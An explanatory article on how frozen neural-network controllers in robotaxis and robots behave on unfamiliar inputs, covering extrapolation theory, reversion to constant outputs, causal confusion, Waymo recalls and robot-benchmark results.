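# How a frozen learned controller behaves in situations outside its training, and what happens when it must act anyway

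## What is a frozen learned controller, and when is a situation new to it?

A frozen learned controller is a neural network that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions and whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while the machine is in use. Such networks help to drive robotaxis, fly drones and move robot arms. Because the world keeps changing after training ends, the network will eventually receive readings unlike anything in its training data. A chatbot can decline a question, but a car at 100 km/h can't do the equivalent, because it will travel about 28 metres in the next second whatever the network outputs.

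Driverless taxis have left an unusually full public record of what happens then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). US rules require it to file a public report whenever it recalls its software.

### How training sets the weights

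Roboticists often call a controller a policy. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write a policy as π(x) = u, where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings and u is the action. A real machine has access only to observations, such as camera images and its own speed, and not to the full state, so in practice a controller is a function from what the machine observes to what it does next. When that function is a neural network with weights θ, choosing θ determines the output for every possible observation, including those nobody thought of.

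Behaviour cloning chooses θ by imitating an expert, usually a human operator. Engineers record the situations the expert faced and the action the expert took in each. They pick a loss, such as the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's, and adjust θ to make the average loss over the recordings as small as they can. The loss measures only how closely the network matches the expert, so if the expert brakes late, the network will learn to brake late too.

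Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The network tries actions, often in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving software this way in a simulator. It also builds "teacher" networks that are too big to run in a car. It distils them, which means it trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce what they do, and uses the students in its cars.

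With either method, the score depends only on situations that appeared in the recordings or the simulator. The controller still produces an output in other situations, as a by-product of fitting its weights to the training situations.

### A toy lane-keeper

A controller with one input and one output shows how loose that by-product can be. The input x is a car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, in metres, positive to the right. The output u is the sideways movement that the steering produces by the next step, a tenth of a second later. (Real steering turns the car first and shifts it afterwards; the toy leaves this out.) Correct steering is proportional to the offset and points back to the centre:

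u = −k·x, with k = 0.1

An expert demonstrates how to keep a car centred on a straight road, never straying more than 0.5 m from the centre, and behaviour cloning fits a network to the recordings. At each step, the correct command reduces the car's offset by a tenth. A car that starts 50 cm too far right moves 5 cm left on the first step and is about 17 cm from the centre after ten steps.

The recordings determine the network's output between −0.5 m and 0.5 m. At 2 m, the same rule gives 20 cm to the left, but a network could output 20 cm, output 5 cm or steer further right there and fit the recordings equally well.

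### Fixed weights, changing memory

"Frozen" means only that the controller's weights, θ, stay fixed. Waymo's perception network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings over time, so its output can depend on earlier readings as well as the present frame. This kind of memory can change behaviour during a trip, and even allow limited adaptation, without changing θ. Frozen weights also do not guarantee repeatable behaviour. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that machine-learning systems may behave differently on identical sensor inputs, and some policies output probabilities and draw an action from them at random.

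Robotaxi software is frozen during a trip and replaced between releases. Waymo describes a cycle in which an automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, and the company generates better alternatives as training data, retrains the software, tests it in simulation, and deploys the new version only after a safety review. A fault can persist until the software is replaced. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing by Waymo with the US road-safety regulator, traces one fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. The first known case came on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release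 schedule. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but the cars could not learn from them.

There is still a good argument for freezing. If the weights changed on the road, the test results might no longer apply to the controller in use. A United Nations working party on vehicle rules considered the matter when it discussed CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from the trade bodies of parts suppliers and carmakers. The French delegate welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it. The delegate of the International Telecommunication Union went further and advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning, meaning learning that continues inside the vehicle. Developers can also replace frozen software across a fleet fairly quickly. After a later recall over freeway construction zones, every Waymo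 capable of driverless operation had new software within two weeks, from 16 to 29 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

### Outside the training data, inside the permitted conditions

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it very rarely or never. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition for whole data sets, which are in-distribution only if their inputs and correct answers have the same joint distribution, P(X, Y), as in training. By that standard, nearly everything on a public road is slightly OOD. There is no natural threshold at which a single input becomes OOD, either. The toy lane-keeper has no recordings at 0.51 m or 2 m, but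 only the 2 m input should be a concern.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a different boundary, set by people. It consists of the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft, as summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

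An ODD describes the conditions a controller is meant to handle, but training may not have prepared it for all of them, so a situation can be inside the ODD and still be new to the controller. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may never have learned it because it appears in only a handful of training images. The network can also fail to learn a sign that the data did cover, because of how its developers set up the training.

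### Three kinds of novelty

The simplest kind of new situation is an unfamiliar input, such as a road surface, a vehicle or a light level absent from training. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision network trained on daytime images and deployed at night, and the 2 m offset in the toy example is another. An input can look new and still be harmless. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes and then encounters a bigger cube or a sphere in place of one of them. Both look unlike the training data, but the robot can probably stack the bigger cube, while the sphere is beyond what it learned.

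Familiar inputs may also come to need a different action. A green light means go in almost every recording, but not when a police officer stands in the junction and holds the traffic back. In this case P(Y|X) changes, which Tamang and colleagues call semantic shift. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they did not reliably stay stopped for hand signals. In the toy, suppose roadworks close the right-hand side of the lane, so the car should drive half a metre left of the old centre. When the car is at the old centre, the offset is still 0, the most typical value in the recordings, but the learned command to stay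 put is now wrong.

The officer is a less clear example than the roadworks. He is visible, so the full camera image differs from that of an ordinary green light, and a network with enough officers in its training data could learn the exception. Waymo gives hand signals as an example of situations "far outside its standard training data", which would make them unfamiliar inputs. The classification depends on how much of the scene one counts as the input. A street that became one-way overnight, before anyone put up the sign, is a clearer example, because no image of it could show the change. Altered physics can have the same effect. If the tyres lose grip and the camera images don't show why, the view is the same but the same steering command moves the car differently.

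A situation can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) treats driving conditions as combinations of separate factors and measures novelty by how many factors differ from training. If the recordings cover rain by day and dry roads by night, rain at night is one factor away from both. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studies a similar problem in robots that carry out a series of subtasks. Training covers some of the series, and the test adds valid recombinations of the same subtasks. Covering every combination in training is hard because the number grows so quickly. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and an eleventh such factor raises the total to about four million.

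To show this, the toy example needs a second input, speed. Suppose the recordings contain offsets up to 0.5 m at 30 km/h but only up to 0.1 m at 100 km/h. An offset of 0.4 m at 100 km/h is then new, although each reading is ordinary on its own. This is covariate shift again, but checking each sensor separately would not detect it.

### Lack of data and randomness in the world

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains even with more recordings of the same kind. For example, ten thousand recordings of children standing on kerbs would improve the estimate of how often they step out, but would not settle whether a particular child is about to.

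Both kinds of uncertainty appear in the toy example if the expert's hand is unsteady. At an offset of 0.3 m, the recorded commands might scatter by a centimetre around the correct 3 cm. More recordings there would make the average more precise but would not reduce the scatter. At 2 m there are no recordings to average. A designer can plan around known odds, for instance by slowing down near kerbs, but when epistemic uncertainty is high, the odds are unknown.

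### Why a moving controller has no neutral output

A controller works in a closed loop, in which its actions change what it observes next. By contrast, a program that sorts X-rays can set a doubtful one aside for a doctor to read later. Waymo distinguishes closed-loop operation from open-loop testing on replayed recordings, where the surrounding traffic moves but never reacts to the car.

The loop also runs fast. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the trajectory planner about 10 times and the flight controller about 200 times, so the flight controller sends about twenty low-level commands for every new plan. If the planner fails to produce a new plan, the motors still receive commands, perhaps based on the end of the old plan or on a default that an engineer wrote beforehand.

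Every way of "doing nothing" is an action with consequences. Holding the last steering command takes a car out of its lane when the bend tightens. Zero steering leaves the toy car at whatever offset it had, and zero thrust makes a drone fall. Braking is often the least bad option, but it can still put a car in the path of the lorry behind or leave it standing on a railway crossing. If the designer doesn't decide what the controller should do in unfamiliar situations, the weights or the default code will determine what it does.

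### The parts of a driverless car

The learned controller does not drive alone. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, and the International Transport Forum applies the term "automated vehicle" mainly to vehicles that can do so without human help inside their ODD. Waymo's version has these main parts:

- Learned perception turns camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and a description of the scene.
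- Learned planning predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.
- A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, adds hints about rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, but is too slow for real-time control.
- A safety layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law; Waymo describes its own as AI-based, so it may have blind spots from training too.

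When normal operation cannot or should not continue, a fallback takes over, often a minimal-risk manoeuvre that ends in a stop. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives advice or confirmation, but the car still does the driving. That person may need several seconds to understand the scene and answer, and the car must keep issuing control commands in the meantime.

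## What does a neural network output when its input is unlike its training data?

The recordings don't determine what the toy lane-keeper does 2 m from the centre, but in practice the network's structure and training narrow the possibilities. Researchers have described three patterns. When a network is made of a common type of unit, its output continues in a straight line beyond the training data. Classifiers made of the same units give one answer a probability close to 1 when the input is far enough from the data. Networks that take in images or text often drift towards one fixed output, almost regardless of the input. The last two patterns can both hold because they concern different ways of being far from the data.

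### Straight lines

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the graph of a whole ReLU network is also made of straight pieces. Training places the corners where the data bend. Beyond the data, there are no examples that require more corners, and the outermost piece continues indefinitely.

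Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The error in its slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes squared loss and an idealised form of training, in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimally small steps. They also trained ordinary networks and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range. The fit always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

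Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear relation everywhere, given enough data covering every direction. Errors outside the data were much larger when they held one input fixed during training, or kept some inputs only positive or only negative.

The lane-keeper meets the condition because its correct rule, u = −0.1x, is a straight line and its recordings cover offsets on both sides. The theory therefore predicts a command of about 20 cm to the left at 2 m, four times the largest in the recordings. This command is sensitive to small errors at the edge of the data. If the network's line is too shallow from 0.45 m outward, with a slope of 0.06 instead of 0.1, the command at 0.5 m is 4.8 cm instead of 5 cm, but at 2 m it is 13.8 cm instead of 20 cm.

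Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. Above 3, a ReLU network continues along a straight line, roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but 14 of the 15 GELU networks kept growing in both.

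Engineers can prevent runaway outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose network outputs extreme voltages when its camera picks up brighter pixels than any in training. The paper proves that, in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size) keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's small experiments, the output soon levelled off, though a bounded output can still be wrong.

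### Growing confidence

A classifier gives each possible class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

Far from the training data, a ReLU classifier's scores change linearly as the input moves farther away in a fixed direction, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. With two classes, such as "stop" and "go", a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

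Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's probability for some class as close to 1 as one likes. The proof requires that no two class scores have exactly the same slopes in any region where the network is linear, which is almost always true of trained networks. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, only means that x must be multiplied by a larger number to reach the same near-certainty.

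The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it therefore does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. It also does not hold for every learned classifier. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

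### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks whose inputs consist of many numbers, such as all the pixels of an image. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs tended to approach what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the best output for a network that has to give the same one every time:

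f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct output for example i, and L is the loss. The input does not appear in the formula. The value of the OCS depends on the loss, and they tested three:

- With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 30% of the training images show cats, the OCS gives "cat" a probability of 30%.
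- With mean squared error, it is the average of the correct outputs.
- With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, it is the mean and standard deviation of the correct outputs across the whole data set.

They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on data that differed in a known way.

| Data set | Training data | Change in the test data |
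|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs in ten classes | Noise and other synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome | Product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS Living-17 | Living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS Non-living-26 | Objects | New subclasses of the same classes |
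| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | Faces labelled with age | Blur |
| WILDS Amazon | Product reviews | Reviews by other users |

The OOD score measures how unfamiliar a test set is, using a simple classifier trained to tell the test set from the training data. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The score can mislead because a test set that contained only one kind of training image would be easy to pick out, and so score high, although the network might handle it well.

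As the OOD score rose, the outputs moved closer to the OCS fairly consistently across losses, architectures, and both image and text data. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the OCS.

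In Kang and colleagues' explanation, unfamiliar inputs weaken the signal passing through a network until the biases largely determine the output. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the directions W responds to than signals from training inputs do, so the product is smaller, and the loss of strength builds up from layer to layer. For instance, if a late layer computes 2h + 0.1, where h is the incoming signal, a familiar input with h = 1 gives 2.1, while an unfamiliar one with h = 0.05 gives 0.2, half of which is the bias. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening on rotated digits and noisy photographs, and found the same trend in a larger ImageNet network. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant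 solution (OCS).

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors, moved a digit classifier's outputs further from the OCS and produced stronger internal signals than ordinary digits. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the OCS when the images were blurred, but when they were speckled with impulse noise it predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both cases fit the explanation, since an unfamiliar input can still contain a pattern that the weights respond to strongly. They say that they cannot yet predict when reversion will occur.

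### Which pattern to expect

Rocha and colleagues argue that the results on divergence and reversion hold in different settings. They expect divergence in networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation, such as one that computes a steering command from a few measurements. Reversion is more likely with high-dimensional inputs. The two lines of work also use different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its direction, which strengthens every signal it already produces. The work on reversion uses noise or unusual drawing styles, which change the pattern while the pixels stay within their normal range.

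A lane-keeper that reads its offset as a single number will probably extrapolate in a straight line, so at 2 m off-centre it steers back strongly. A controller that works from camera images may instead revert to a default output, because the view from 2 m off-centre is unfamiliar. If it was trained with a squared-error loss, that default is the average recorded command, which is roughly zero because the expert corrected to the left about as often as to the right. The car then steers straight ahead, still 2 m from where it should be, and any bend or slope in the road can carry it further out. If the recordings had come from a circuit with mostly left-hand bends, the car would steer slightly left.

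Training the network to output a standard deviation as well would help only to a limited extent. If the recorded offsets are spread evenly between −0.5 m and 0.5 m, the commands have a standard deviation of about 3 cm. A network that reverts to the optimal constant solution (OCS) at 2 m would therefore output a command of 0 cm with a standard deviation of about 3 cm, when the correct command is 20 cm. That spread covers only what the expert did in familiar situations, although Kang and colleagues describe the OCS as the "maximally cautious prediction".

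Rocha and colleagues consider reversion in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an output that is plainly diverging. That seems right for steering. A simple limit on commands would catch a command to move 5 m sideways in a tenth of a second, but it would miss a mistaken zero, because zero is the most ordinary steering command.

### Making the default cautious

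Kang and colleagues also showed that a designer can choose the default. They gave an image classifier the option to abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−4) = 5p − 4

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.8. Answering therefore pays only above 80% confidence.

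One network was trained to predict the reward for each option: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It then chose the option with the highest prediction. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. The optimal constant solution (OCS), the best prediction that ignores the input, is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and a network that reverts to it will abstain. In tests on four data sets, this network abstained more often as the images became less like its training data. A standard classifier, trained with cross-entropy to name the right class, almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

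The comparison is a little unfair to the standard classifier. If it reverts to its default, it gives each of the ten classes about 10%. A rule to abstain below 80% confidence would catch this, but someone has to add that rule. The network's default is cautious only if the training objective made it so. Ordinary behaviour cloning does not, because its loss counts only errors on the recordings.

### Defaults in language models

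Later experiments with language models support the point about objectives. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 7B, already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on quiz questions. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model defaulted to a "blind guess" based on the unfamiliar examples in the further training rather than on all of them. In one multiple-choice test, they set up the training so that the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C.

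They then trained models by reinforcement learning, with +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

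Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing is always the best strategy. They attribute much of the confident fabrication that remains after training to this kind of scoring. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence and added a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome. This improved both accuracy and calibration (how well stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers).

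### Defaults in robots

Given an unfamiliar input, a robot's learned controller often produces a familiar movement rather than an average one. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm trained to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. Its controller was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. When shown pictures of a cat or a dog, it replayed one or two of the recorded sequences almost exactly, instead of freezing or moving erratically.

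This resembles reversion, but the type of policy makes a difference. A network trained with squared error outputs one action, so its best output when it can't use its input is the mean. A diffusion policy samples from a distribution, so its best output in that case would be a random draw from all the demonstrations, and each draw would look like a normal grasp. The robot in He and colleagues' study varied less than that, keeping to one or two sequences out of 30.

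Much larger models show a similar tendency under milder changes. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large pretrained network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. They changed the instructions or moved the objects in 381 trials. The robot followed a behaviour from its demonstrations in 69% of trials, did what the new situation required or came close in 27%, and moved without any structure in only 4%. A second model, GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviour in 73%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that still grasped at empty air after the experimenters removed the object. These studies did not measure how close the models' outputs were to an optimal constant, so they do not directly test Kang and colleagues' hypothesis.

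A typical expert action is sometimes safer than the average of the experts' actions. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average steers into it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports that policies trained to output a single action failed every trial on four synthetic tasks with several valid routes, because they averaged the routes. The problem may be rarer in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared single-action and generative policies on 28 common robot benchmarks and found similar results on most. On three tasks where they looked for distinct alternative actions, they found none, and replacing a generative policy's sampled action with its mean lowered success by only two to four percentage points. They also found that generative policies produce more plausible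 actions on unfamiliar observations, though a plausible action can still be wrong, as the grasp at thin air was.

Designers can also build a default for unfamiliar inputs into the architecture. *XQCfD* (2026) describes a policy that copies the expert in familiar states and gives every possible action equal probability in all others. This suits a robot that is still learning and needs to explore, but it would make a self-driving car steer at random.

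## Why do controllers that pass their tests fail when details change?

Engineers usually test a controller in situations much like those in its training data. There, several rules can produce the same correct actions, so a good score does not show which rule the network has learned. When a detail changes, such as the position of a bottle or the angle of a camera, those rules produce different actions, and a network that learned the wrong one can fail. Researchers have found failures of this kind in driving networks, large robot models and game-playing programs.

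### Cues and causes

In behaviour cloning, the loss is the same whether the network predicts the expert's action from what caused it or from something that merely occurred alongside it.

Suppose engineers give the toy lane-keeper a second input, its own previous command. Each of the expert's commands reduces the offset by a tenth, so each command is also nine-tenths of the one before. At 30 cm to the right, the expert moves the car 3 cm left. The next offset is 27 cm, and the next command is 2.7 cm. Apart from the first step of each recording, two rules fit the data perfectly:

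u_t = −0.1·x_t

u_t = 0.9·u_{t−1}

The second rule ignores the road. If a gust pushes a centred car 30 cm to the right, the rule outputs zero because the previous command was zero, and it does the same at every later step. No number of extra recordings from the same calm road would expose this fault, but recordings with gusts would, because only the first rule predicts what the expert does after a gust.

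### Causal confusion

This fault is usually called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Its example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can match the recorded driving well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian ahead. A network without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, so it drives better despite having less information.

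To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Both policies in a pair had the same architecture and the same demonstrations, but one also received the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the ones that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as their counterparts, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the number had a lower prediction error but scored worse in the game.

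The same symptom appeared in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, set in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the shorter distance and more frequent human interventions also suggest that it drove worse.

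To fix this, they tested which inputs matter. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried different subsets in the game, and kept those that scored well. On the simple control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues rejected the causal diagnosis. They pointed out that the networks in these experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so behaviour cloning would find the expert's rule if it had enough varied data and a network able to represent that rule. They blamed the failures on limited data and unsuitable models. Feedback made these problems worse, they argued, because a controller that relies on its last action will repeat its own mistakes. When they repeated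 the experiments with better optimisation and different networks, plain behaviour cloning gave reasonable results.

The toy example suggests that both sides are partly right. Varied data would solve the problem, as Spencer and colleagues argue, but driving on a calm road never produces it. They also agree that the symptom occurs, and describe a car that keeps braking because it has just braked.

The problem still affects current robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a large robot model and trained a small network to add corrections to its actions, using the moments when a human operator took over. The training target was the operator's action minus the model's action. If the small network also receives the model's action, it can learn to cancel that action out, and must then learn the operator's whole action from a handful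 of takeovers. In a simulated thermal pad placement task, the frozen model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with corrections, but only 40% when the correcting network could see the model's action. There were few trials, but the difference is large. Guo and colleagues add that each known case of causal confusion has needed its own fix, unless an expert is available to answer queries during training.

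### The inertia problem

A car stopped at a red light usually remains stopped in the next frame of the recording. If the recording has ten frames a second and the car waits 30 seconds, the expert keeps it still in 299 of 300 frames. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore predict the expert's action in nearly every frame with the rule "if stopped, stay stopped", and may then fail to move when the light turns green.

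In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem and measured it in a driving simulator. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they added training data. On most tests, networks trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 100, because the extra hours added little variety.

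The network needs the speed input to judge when to accelerate or brake, so removing it is not a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues instead made the network also predict the speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

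Two networks trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds behaved differently. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. The recordings did not rule out either behaviour.

Later papers treat these faults as unsolved. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls copying the previous action the most common form of causal confusion. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still reports inertia in networks that receive the car's speed as input. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and lists remedies, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training.

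### What the robot benchmarks found

LIBERO, a standard test for vision-language-action models (VLAs), is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a model can score above 90% largely by replaying movements from training.

*LIBERO-PRO* changes one feature of a task at a time. Success rates could fall from over 90% to 0% when objects were moved or tasks were altered, but the three models tested coped better with new colours, sizes and backgrounds. When an object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, two older models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time because the gripper went to the object's usual place. The newer π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. In another test, the robot could put a bowl on a stove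 and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of rewording the instruction, reporting severe sensitivity in one place and stability in another. Even stability would not prove understanding, because the robot made nearly the same movement when the experimenters replaced the instruction with "xxx".

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, some of them variants of one another, under seven kinds of change. On average, a new camera view lowered success rates by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose for the arm lowered them by 60, compared with 25 for a reworded instruction and 23 for a new background. With a new camera view, π0 fell from 94% to 16%, and six of the ten models scored below 30%, but OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, still scored 60%. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without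 a camera on the robot's wrist scored only 17%. The experimenters had moved only the external camera, so the wrist camera's close-up view was still familiar.

To find out why rewording did so little harm, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on one group of tasks but fell sharply on long tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In training, the scene had been enough to predict what to do, so the network could perform well with little use of the instruction.

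The largest of these tests is *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026). It applies 22 perturbations to camera images, instructions, the arm's readings of its own position, its commands and its surroundings. Each perturbation has three strengths, and every model attempts 40 tasks five times at each strength. Including 200 unperturbed trials per model, the seven models made 93,800 attempts. The last column of the table gives the success rate under perturbation as a share of the normal success rate.

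| Model | Year of its paper or release | Normal success | Perturbed success | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 2024 | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| π0.5 | 2025 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| UniVLA | 2025 | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 2026 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 2026 | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| TBD-VLA | 2026 | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |

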